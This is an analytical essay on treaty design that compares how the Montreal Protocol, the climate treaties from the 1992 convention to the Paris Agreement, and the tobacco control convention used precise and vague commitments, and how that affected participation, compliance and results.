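The 1987 Montreal Protocol let members tighten an existing limit without new ratifications, through a procedure called adjustment. An adjustment needed two thirds of the votes, cast by countries that together accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest users great influence. In 1990, governments replaced the consumption test with the current requirement for separate majorities of developed and developing countries, and they used the adjustment procedure almost at once.

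| Cut in CFC consumption by industrialised countries | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | 1998 | 1995 | – |
| 75% | – | – | 1994 |
| 85% | – | 1997 | – |
| 100% | – | 2000 | 1996 |

In five years, the parties went from agreeing to halve CFC use by 1998 to agreeing to end it by 1996. They can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers through an adjustment, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment. In London in June 1990, they adopted one of each. The adjustment took effect for every party in March 1991. The amendment took effect in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it.

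The parties made these early adjustments by consensus, so the voting rule can't have directly forced them on anyone. It may have discouraged parties from holding out, but it is easier to show that fewer ratifications were needed.

From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and they later banned imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The 1990 amendment added a ban on exports to non-members from 1993. A non-member could avoid these measures by showing that it met the protocol's limits. The protocol also couldn't enter into force until at least 11 states accounting for at least two thirds of global consumption in 1986 had ratified it, so the first countries to join didn't risk acting alone.

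Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) argues that the trade measures made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined. This may explain why every state joined such a precise treaty, even though Bernauer and colleagues found that quantified targets usually reduce participation in environmental treaties. Trade measures rely on customs officers being able to recognise the goods. A ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, proved impractical.

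China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first and asked for help with the cost of switching away from ozone-depleting substances. In 1990 the industrialised countries agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs through a Multilateral Fund. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. According to *Expanding the Watch*, a World Meteorological Organization article, an Executive Committee manages the fund, and UN agencies, the World Bank and individual donor countries carry out its projects.

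Much of what developing countries can be asked to do still depends on the fund, which is now under financial strain. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel estimated the fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The secretariat calls the total adequate, but it is 57 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate.

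A country that expects to miss a limit under the Montreal Protocol can report itself to a committee of ten parties. The committee looks for the cause and recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer money, issue a caution or suspend the country's privileges under the protocol, including the right to trade as a member. Russia and several of its neighbours reported in 1995 that they expected to miss their limits, after the Soviet economy collapsed. Over Russia's objections, the parties restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and linked international aid to progress on a phase-out plan. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late.

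Chayes and Chayes would recognise this as a capacity problem, and aid was a large part of the solution. But the parties could also impose a penalty, and they could use aid and penalties only because everyone knew exactly how far Russia was from the limit.

### From CFCs to Kigali

Later amendments extended the protocol to more chemicals. The London amendment of 1990 added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, both used as solvents. The Copenhagen amendment of 1992 added methyl bromide, a pesticide, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as less harmful substitutes for CFCs. A 1997 amendment required licences for imports and exports, to combat smuggling. The Beijing amendment of 1999 extended the HCFC controls to production and added bromochloromethane.

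Countries agreed the largest extension in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after seven years of talks. Industry had replaced many CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment sets three timetables.

| Countries | First controls | Final cut from baseline |
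|---|---|---|
| Industrialised countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The vague wording of the 1985 convention helped the parties add HFCs to the protocol, the first chemicals in it that do not deplete ozone. The secretariat explains that the legal justification came from the convention's general duty to prevent "adverse effects", which the convention defines to include changes in climate. If the convention had instead listed ozone-depleting chemicals, the parties would have had a weaker legal basis for adding HFCs. This resembles Canfil's finding that lawyers extend broad wording to new technology more readily than specific wording. But India and China argued for years that HFCs belonged under the climate convention, so the broad wording didn't settle the matter quickly.

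By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and almost all parties had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. These are good results, but meeting the first targets is little evidence of how countries will handle the later ones, because most developing countries have so far had only to freeze their use. The freeze is set at a baseline that adds an allowance for HCFCs to their average HFC use in 2020–2022. Their production and consumption of HFCs began to fall in 2023, a year before the freeze. Companies may have been preparing for the controls, or they may have bought extra HFCs in the baseline years and then used up their stocks.

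### Results, and the CFC-11 test

Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. Ozone recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, measured against levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

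A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the treaty's success. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. One of the scientists involved estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak levels.

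CFC-11 was the strongest test of compliance. Countries had reported almost no production since the mid-2000s, and the worldwide phase-out took effect in 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere much more slowly than expected. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators should decline over time, so new production was the likelier explanation.

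The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the increase.

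Monitoring worked, but scientists reported the increase in print only about six years after it began. They found it by measuring the air, not through the treaty's reporting system, and China's official figures had shown nothing wrong. They could locate the source of much of the increase only because two stations happened to be downwind, and they never found the source of the rest. The precise limit also mattered, because nobody could defend new production of a chemical whose permitted level was zero.

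The same method has since exposed a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product. In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. The existing ozone monitoring network is shrinking, and the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

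A precise exemption for feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, is also causing trouble. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this material would escape and that its production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment had already found larger emissions than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. A company that leaks feedstock may still comply fully with the production limits, so the leaks won't show up in compliance figures.

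### Did the convention cause the protocol?

The order of events rules out some of the simpler explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | British scientists publish the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole |
| September 1986 | DuPont, the largest CFC maker, supports international limits |
| December 1986 | Formal talks on the protocol begin |
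| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| Autumn 1987 | Scientists release measurements from flights over Antarctica that tie the hole to chlorine |
| March 1988 | An expert panel reports ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| September 1988 | The Vienna Convention enters into force |
| January 1989 | The Montreal Protocol enters into force |
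| June 1990 | The parties agree to end CFC use by 2000 |

The case for the Vienna Convention is that it kept the two camps talking when they could agree on nothing else. The workshops that followed were informal, so officials and scientists could examine the options without defending a national position. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986 did much to break the deadlock.

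The Vienna Convention entered into force a year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, so the convention's conference of the parties could not have prepared the protocol's text. UNEP ran the talks instead, under a resolution that needed no ratification. Governments could in principle have passed that resolution without a convention, but if they had failed to agree on any treaty, they might not have agreed to schedule another conference.

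The ozone hole is the most popular rival explanation. It alarmed the public just as governments were returning to the subject. But Benedick says that negotiators deliberately left the hole out of the talks because nobody had yet established its cause. Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) argues that it still changed the mood of the talks and made precaution easier to defend. This is plausible, since delegates could hardly have forgotten about the hole while they negotiated. But the strongest evidence about its cause came too late for the Montreal deal, so the hole explains the 1990 decision to phase out CFCs altogether much better than it explains the 50 per cent cut agreed in 1987.

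**Substitutes and the small number of producers** made agreement easier. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could develop some within about five years if the market justified them. It didn't announce its phase-out until six months after Montreal. The prospect of limits was part of what made companies develop substitutes, so cheap substitutes can't fully explain the first limits. They do help explain why the parties could move so fast after 1987.

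American pressure came partly from self-interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. Barrett points out that, on the same estimates, the country would have gained more than $1.3 trillion even if it had made the cuts alone. An environmental group's lawsuit had also forced the agency to consider domestic rules, which gave American companies a reason to want the same limits on foreign competitors. Members of Congress introduced bills to restrict imports from countries that didn't act.

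The European Community moved from wanting little more than a freeze to accepting a 50 per cent cut, partly because of pressure from Washington and West Germany's support for controls. Three countries at a time represented the Community in the talks, and by luck the July 1987 rotation replaced Britain, which opposed deep cuts, with West Germany.

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in a 1997 study that countries' cuts in CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989 were consistent with what they would have done voluntarily. If so, the early protocol required little extra of them. But the study ends before most of the binding limits took effect, and companies that cut production in 1988 or 1989 already knew limits were coming. The result is also hard to extend to the developing countries, which joined later and received money to comply.

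Judging by the timing, the convention played a modest part in the Montreal Protocol. The ozone hole, American pressure and an industry with few producers could have led to limits without it, although the resolution probably brought them sooner. The protocol itself did more than the convention to tighten the limits later, because its adjustment procedure let the parties act on new science within months. The convention's general duty became useful again in 2016, with the Kigali Amendment.

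The delay in 1985 may even have been fortunate. The precise rules proposed at the time were an aerosol ban, which would not have covered refrigerators or foam, and a cap on production capacity, which would have allowed European output to grow. A protocol based on either would have been firm and easy for its sponsors to obey, but much weaker than the one governments adopted in Montreal.

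## The climate treaties, from the 1992 convention to the Paris Agreement

Climate negotiators followed the ozone model. In May 1992 they adopted a general treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and in December 1997 they added the Kyoto Protocol, which set numerical limits. The ozone limits kept tightening after the first protocol, but the climate rules became looser again. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target, and the text doesn't clearly oblige it to reach that target.

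### An aim spread over two paragraphs

Perhaps the hardest issue in the 1992 talks was whether emission targets for developed countries should be legally binding, according to Bodansky, in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*. The European Community, Japan and most other countries wanted a commitment to return carbon dioxide emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, but the United States refused.

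The compromise was Article 4(2), which applies to the countries listed in Annex I, meaning the industrialised countries and most of the former communist states of Europe. In the text published by the United Nations (1992), the target is in pieces:

- Paragraph (a) says that each of these countries "shall adopt" policies to limit its emissions. It then recognises that a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. This gives a date but no baseline year.
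- Paragraph (b) says that they must report on their policies and projected emissions, "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". This gives a baseline year, but takes its date from paragraph (a).

No sentence in the 1992 convention requires a country to return its emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. An inspector could check whether a government had adopted policies and filed reports, but could not find it in breach of a limit. Negotiators had considered even softer wording. A draft in the United Nations archive has "guideline" where the final text has "aim".

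Governments that liked the target combined its separate parts into a single aim. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994) describes the aim as a return to 1990 levels "by the end of the present decade". The Community had set itself the same objective for carbon dioxide in October 1990, so a strict reading required nothing new of it.

The words "individually or jointly" also allowed a rich country whose emissions had grown to argue that the group had achieved the aim. By 2000, emissions in the richer Annex I countries had risen about 8 per cent above their 1990 level, but emissions in the former communist countries had fallen by more than a third as their economies collapsed. The total for the whole group was slightly below the 1990 level.

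The soft wording attracted members quickly. According to the ratification list in the United Nations treaty series, the United States ratified the convention on 15 October 1992, five months after the text was adopted, and it entered into force in March 1994.

The convention was much more exact about when governments had to revisit the wording. Article 4(2)(d) required the first conference of the parties to review whether paragraphs (a) and (b) were adequate and to take "appropriate action". A second review was due by the end of 1998.

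### Berlin, Geneva and Kyoto

The first conference met in Berlin in 1995 and found the two paragraphs inadequate. In a decision called the Berlin Mandate, it opened talks, due to finish in 1997, on numerical limits for developed countries and ruled out new commitments for developing countries. Bodansky notes that the mandate did not settle whether the limits would be binding. A year later, most governments called for binding limits in a ministerial declaration in Geneva.

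The climate case is better evidence for framework treaties than the ozone case. The climate convention's own conference carried out the review, opened the talks and adopted the result, whereas the Vienna Convention was not yet in force when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. But a fixed review date doesn't guarantee an outcome. The parties began the second review in 1998, could not agree on any conclusions, and have never completed it.

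The Kyoto Protocol set a limit on each developed country's total emissions of six greenhouse gases over the five years from 2008 to 2012.

| Party | Yearly average allowed, relative to 1990 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | −8% | Complied as a group |
| United States | −7% | Never ratified |
| Japan | −6% | Complied by buying units abroad |
| Canada | −6% | Withdrew in December 2012 |
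| Russia | 0% | Stayed far below its limit |
| Australia | +8% | Complied |

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a limit 8 per cent below that level received allowances for 92 million tonnes a year over five years, or 460 million in total. If it emitted 480 million over that period, it had to buy 20 million from countries with allowances to spare, or earn credits by paying for cuts abroad. If it did neither, it would lose 26 million from its next allocation, the shortfall plus a 30 per cent penalty.

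The protocol therefore set a precise total but left open how to reach it. In *Rational design in motion*, Thompson (2010) studied the negotiations to find out why governments wanted this flexibility, and concludes that uncertainty, for example about future costs, explains the 1997 design well, but that governments later used their bargaining power to loosen the design and reduce their own burden.

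The Kyoto Protocol's rule on entry into force gave some countries a lot of bargaining power. Ratifying countries had to account for at least 55 per cent of the developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia 17 per cent, so once President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, it could not enter into force without Russia. In November 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests. Russia ratified three years later, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

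The American refusal was predictable. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but set no limits for developing countries over the same period. The Berlin Mandate had already ruled out such limits. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

### Perfect compliance with Kyoto

On paper, the Kyoto Protocol had one of the best compliance records of any environmental treaty in its first period. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used final emissions data for the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine emitted more than their limits, by a combined total of about 1 per cent of the emissions the protocol capped. All nine covered the excess with emissions units from elsewhere, so every country complied.

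As a group, the countries beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But Shishlov and colleagues estimate that 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", meaning surplus allowances that former communist countries held because their emissions had collapsed in the early 1990s. The rules for counting forests and land use contributed another 0.4 billion. The group would still have complied if it had lost only one of these advantages. If the two figures can be added, though, losing both would have left it about 0.2 billion tonnes a year over its limit.

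Russia's limit was precise and binding, but it had almost no depth. The 2008 financial crisis also cut emissions in most of the other countries just as the period began.

The perfect record also leaves out the United States and Canada, the two countries with the greatest difficulty complying. Canada ratified in 2002 and was supposed to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. Its environment minister said that buying enough units to comply would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the period ended, so it was never formally in breach. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that full participation by both countries would have reduced the group's surplus by 1 billion tonnes a year, but the group as a whole would still have met its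 target.

Kyoto's precise rule made Canada's failure to comply obvious, which the theory of compliance predicts should hurt a country. The Canadian government chose to accept the embarrassment rather than buy the emissions units it needed. The formal penalty was a deduction from the country's next allocation, which could not stop Canada because a country could avoid it by refusing a further allocation. Kyoto had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade measures.

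### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

Kyoto's effect is hard to estimate because the governments most willing to cut emissions were also the most willing to accept limits.

Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), dealt with this by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto limits. They reasoned that joining the court shows a willingness to join treaties but has no direct effect on emissions. In data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, Kyoto limits reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. They did not reduce the emissions caused by what each country consumed, because emissions from producing its imports offset the cut, so global emissions may not have fallen.

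The court's members include every country in the European Union, which was adopting other energy and climate policies in the same years, so the estimate may partly reflect the effects of those policies.

Other studies compare countries with limits to similar countries without them.

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Martínez-Zarzoso (2016) | Matches similar countries among 170 and compares how their emissions changed | A measurable reduction |
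| Almer and Winkler (2017) | Builds a "synthetic" twin for each country, a weighted mix of others that had tracked its emissions | Very little evidence of a reduction among the major emitters |
| Maamoun (2019) | Uses a related method to estimate the average effect across the group | About 7 per cent below the level expected without Kyoto |

The last two results may conflict less than they seem to. If a synthetic twin typically misses a country's true path by 10 per cent, a cut of 7 per cent in that country would be hard to detect. Averaged over 36 countries with independent errors, the typical miss shrinks to 10/√36, or about 1.7 per cent, and a cut of the same size becomes detectable. But the errors are not fully independent, because a recession or a new European policy affects many countries at once, and averaging does not remove the errors they share.

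A reduction of around 7 per cent in the countries with limits seems plausible, though it's less certain than the agreement between two of the studies suggests. The effect on world emissions was smaller, and could have been zero, since Kyoto's limits covered only about a quarter of global emissions when it came into force.

### Why the limits did not tighten

The climate parties had no equivalent of the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure. They have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive decisions, so they work by consensus. Changing a country's Kyoto limit required ratifications and that country's written consent.

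The parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted a second set of emission limits in Doha in December 2012, to run from 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no new limits. The amendment containing the limits needed 144 ratifications and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

By then most governments had moved on. They had tried to agree on a broader treaty in Copenhagen in 2009 but produced only a political accord. In Durban in 2011, the European Union and many others wanted a new treaty, while India wanted to keep open the option of a conference decision instead. The conference ran 36 hours over time before governments agreed to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Bodansky writes that nobody could say with authority what the last phrase meant.

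This constructive ambiguity let the talks start, and the disagreement then faded. By early 2015 almost all the legal experts accepted that the outcome would be a treaty. However, the vague phrase governed a negotiation, and nobody had to comply with it afterwards.

### Firm procedure and free choice in Paris

The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty, but many of its provisions create no duty. Besides "shall" and "should", it often uses "will", which Bodansky reads as stating only an expectation. Who is bound also depends on the subject of the sentence. "Each Party shall" binds every government individually, while "support shall be provided to developing country Parties" doesn't specify who must provide it.

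| Subject | Wording | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Making a pledge | Each party "shall" prepare, communicate and maintain one | Whether it exists |
| Timing | Each party "shall" communicate a pledge every five years | The filing date |
| Ambition | Each new pledge "will" go beyond the last and reflect the "highest possible ambition" | Sometimes whether it goes further, but hardly whether it is the highest possible |
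| Carrying it out | Parties "shall" pursue domestic measures "with the aim of" achieving it | Whether measures exist |
| National totals for developed countries | They "should" adopt economy-wide cuts | Whether they did, but failure is no breach |

A last dispute over one word nearly ended the Paris conference. The final draft had "shall" where negotiators had agreed on "should". The American delegation objected because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval, and the organisers changed the word back as a drafting error.

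The Paris Agreement reused the 1992 convention's formula of a duty to act "with the aim of" reaching a level of emissions. Unlike the convention, it applies the duty to every country and repeats the process on a schedule. It also left governments almost free to decide what their pledges contained. Of 154 first-round pledges in a database that Tørstad and Wiborg cite, only 32 set an absolute emissions target. Another 78 promised cuts relative to a business-as-usual forecast, which the government itself often supplied. Nine tied emissions to economic output, and 35 listed only policies and actions.

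### Are vague pledges empty boasts?

If vague wording mainly gives governments cover, the vaguest pledges might be the most ambitious, since nobody could hold governments to them. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg, 2023) tested this on the first-round pledges of 148 countries. It scored the ambiguity of each pledge on 20 characteristics, such as which gases the pledge covered and whether it depended on foreign aid. It measured ambition by how much the world would warm if every country matched that pledge. The resulting warming ranged from 1.2°C to more than 5.1°C.

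Vaguer pledges were slightly less ambitious. With all the controls, each extra point of ambiguity was associated with a pledge about 0.07°C weaker. The result is fragile. It shrank to 0.04°C and was no longer significant when a statistical procedure chose the controls, and two other ways of combining the 20 characteristics gave weak or no evidence of a link.

The pattern was clearer among democracies. When the model lets the association vary with democracy, scored from 0 to 1, the change in ambition for each point of ambiguity is 0.025 − 0.209 × democracy. Each additional point of ambiguity is therefore associated with a pledge 0.14°C weaker for a country scoring 0.8, and with practically no difference for one scoring 0.1. Tørstad and Wiborg (2024) report the same pattern in the journal version.

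Tørstad and Wiborg argue that a government unsure how far it can cut emissions makes a vague, low pledge because it fears the embarrassment of missing it and, in democracies, punishment by voters. They support this with an experiment in which 766 people in five democracies chose between invented climate agreements. Raising an agreement's chance of reaching its target from 20 to 50 per cent increased support by 25 percentage points, while doubling the promised cut from 20 to 40 per cent increased it by only 6.

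A simpler explanation is that reluctant governments write pledges that are both vague and weak. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain had some of the vaguest pledges, but so did Syria and South Sudan, where a lack of information is a more plausible reason. The analysis adjusts for income from fossil fuels, but it can't adjust for how much a government wants to act. Either way, the study counts against the idea that vague wording leads governments to promise more. It doesn't show whether governments keep vague pledges less often than precise ones.

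Tørstad, Hovi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ambition Trap*, warn that governments under pressure to make more ambitious pledges may fail to meet them on a large scale, with no enforcement to stop them. An expert survey described in Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement* is more encouraging, because it links pledges that are more ambitious relative to a country's economic strength with greater credibility.

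### The court's reading in 2025

Governments usually interpret vague treaty duties themselves, but in July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, interpreted the climate treaties at the General Assembly's request. Its unanimous advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, found that the Paris Agreement limits each government's discretion over the content of its pledge.

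The court held that:

- Filing a pledge isn't enough. A government's discretion over the content is limited, and its pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition.
- Taken together, the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Paris text mentions both "well below 2°C" and 1.5°C, but the court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal because the parties' later decisions had done so.
- Governments must use due diligence, meaning serious efforts with appropriate means, to achieve what they pledged. The court called the standard stringent because the threat is so grave. A government that tries hard and falls short has not necessarily breached it.
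- The Annex I countries have a binding duty under the 1992 convention to take the lead by limiting their emissions.
- States also have a duty under customary law, which doesn't depend on joining a treaty, to prevent significant harm to the climate.

A breach could oblige a state to stop the conduct and, if a sufficiently direct link to the damage is proved, to pay compensation.

This is a much firmer reading than many negotiators had in mind. They chose "with the aim of" so that missing a target would not in itself be illegal. The court preserved that choice but read the phrase as a standard of effort that a judge could apply. The vague 2015 text therefore became more demanding without an amendment or new ratifications.

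The opinion isn't legally binding and sets no numerical target for any country. "Highest possible ambition" is also still hard to apply. Morgan and Taylor's *COP30* describes a 2025 study from Imperial College London, published ten years after the agreement, as the first to set out how to assess it. National courts can go further. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights law to order its government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from the 1990 level by 2020. But such rulings only constrain governments that obey their courts, and those are probably not the governments most inclined to exploit vague wording.

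### The position in late 2026

The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). The US government sent no delegation to the November 2026 conference in Turkey, the second year it had stayed away (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026). Some participants hope the country will return if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

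Leaving the convention would make it harder for the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can join. American lawyers disagree about whether a president could rejoin the convention based on the Senate's approval in 1992. The customary duties that the International Court described would still apply to the United States, but the country doesn't accept the court's general jurisdiction, so a ruling against it is unlikely.

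Other governments have been slow to follow even the clearest rule in the agreement. They had a binding duty to submit new pledges, with targets for 2035, by February 2025, but there was no penalty for missing the deadline. By the end of September 2025, only about a third of countries had announced a target, according to Dawn's *World on track to dangerous warming, says UN* (2025). The UN Environment Programme's report of October 2026, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), counts new pledges from about two thirds.

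The same report compares those pledges with the cuts needed to limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. According to the report, staying below 1.5°C throughout is no longer possible.

| Year | Cut needed from 2025 emissions | Cut if countries fully carry out their new pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

World emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. The shortfall in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes, or 6 billion against a path that stays below 2°C. Both shortfall figures take into account pledges that depend on conditions such as foreign aid.

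*U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that the world will warm by about 2.6°C this century if countries keep their pledges, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier. The 2025 estimate had itself fallen by 0.3°C, with 0.1°C due to changes in method and another 0.1°C due to American pledges. The UN's analysts warned at the time that the American reduction was unlikely to happen. Projections based on pledges can therefore rise or fall without any country changing its emissions.

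### Stronger on some scales, weaker on others

The treaties' rules on emissions became much more precise from 1992 to 1997, then less so. A Kyoto limit was a number of tonnes, while a Paris pledge may be a list of policies. The rules on procedure mostly became more precise, since the Paris Agreement sets a regular schedule for pledges and extends detailed reporting to nearly every country.

The treaties' **binding force** followed a similar path. The 1992 convention obliged developed countries to adopt policies, Kyoto obliged them to keep their emissions within a total, and Paris went back to requiring policies. The 2025 opinion made the obligations somewhat stricter again by requiring serious effort, but a country that misses its Paris target may still have broken no rule.

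**Participation** narrowed under Kyoto's binding limits and widened again under Paris. Almost every country joined the 1992 convention, but only 38 had Kyoto limits, and one of those never joined and another left. Nearly every country has made a Paris pledge. The wider coverage is a gain because most emissions growth since 1997 has come from countries that Kyoto didn't limit. This pattern fits the finding by Bernauer and colleagues that numerical targets reduce membership, though Kyoto's coverage was narrow mainly because governments deliberately chose that in Berlin. The loose wording of the Paris Agreement did not keep the United States in, even though its government could have stayed and filed a weak pledge.

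**Depth** is the hardest to judge. The 1992 aim probably changed little, and Kyoto may have cut emissions by around 7 per cent in the countries it limited. Paris pledges cover far more emissions and many look more demanding, but nobody has a good estimate of what governments would have done without them. When countries adopted the agreement, the UN expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C under their pledges. It now expects 2.6°C. Over the same decade solar and wind power grew faster than the most optimistic forecasts, so some of that improvement would have happened under any treaty. The UN Environment Programme also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but governments can adopt them for reasons other than Paris, such as cheaper power or cleaner air.

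## The tobacco control treaty and its single protocol

The ozone and climate conventions left nearly all their firm duties to later agreements. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control has some firm duties in its main text, alongside others so loose that a government could hardly breach them. Governments negotiated it through the World Health Organization and adopted it in May 2003. It entered into force in February 2005, and 182 countries and the European Union have joined (Hagen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025, *Report Reveals that Tobacco Control Treaty Progress is Slipping*). The same governments accepted both kinds of wording at once, so differences between countries can't explain why some duties fare better than others.

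### Firm and soft duties side by side

Article 11 of the tobacco control treaty (WHO, 2005) gives each party three years to require health warnings on tobacco packs, and Article 13 gives it five years to act on a ban on advertising, promotion and sponsorship. Article 6 uses only "should" for tax measures and reserves each party's sovereign right to set its own taxes. Parties "shall endeavour" to provide treatment for people who want to quit (Article 14) and need only "consider" laws on the industry's liability (Article 19).

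The table uses WHO's *2023 Global Progress Report* (2023) because the WHO FCTC Secretariat changed most of its questions for the 2025 round, as its *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025) explains. To pass the strict tests, a party must completely ban smoking in every listed indoor setting, require all eight packaging measures, and ban all ten listed forms of marketing.

| Duty | Wording | Parties reporting a basic version | Parties passing the strict test |
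|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-free public places (Article 8) | "Shall", no date | 95% | 38% |
| Public awareness programmes (12) | "Shall", but "as appropriate" | 92% | – |
| No sales to minors (16) | "Shall", no date | 91% | – |
| Health warnings (11) | "Shall", within three years | 90% | 56% |
| Tax policies to reduce smoking (6) | "Should", "as appropriate" | 84% | – |
| Advertising ban (13) | "Shall", within five years, if the constitution allows | 80% | 9% |
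| Treatment in primary care (14) | "Shall endeavour" | 57% | – |
| Civil liability rules for tobacco (19) | "Shall consider" | 36% | – |
| Help for tobacco growers to switch (17) | "Shall", but "as appropriate" | 31% of growing countries | – |

The duties with the softest wording are mostly near the bottom of the table, but wording doesn't explain the order very well. Awareness programmes and help for growers have much the same wording and are at opposite ends. Expense and difficulty probably explain more. A health warning costs a government almost nothing, because the manufacturer prints it, and an inspector can check it on any pack. Treatment needs trained staff and a budget, and a liability law risks a fight with rich companies. The selection problem may apply here too, because negotiators may have set deadlines where they expected little difficulty.

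*Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) tested part of this explanation. The policies a country had before ratifying did not predict which of the treaty's measures it had by 2018 or 2019, except on taxes. Countries that had ratified earlier were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings. So the parties were not simply keeping policies they already had, although the governments that ratified first were probably also the keenest on tobacco control.

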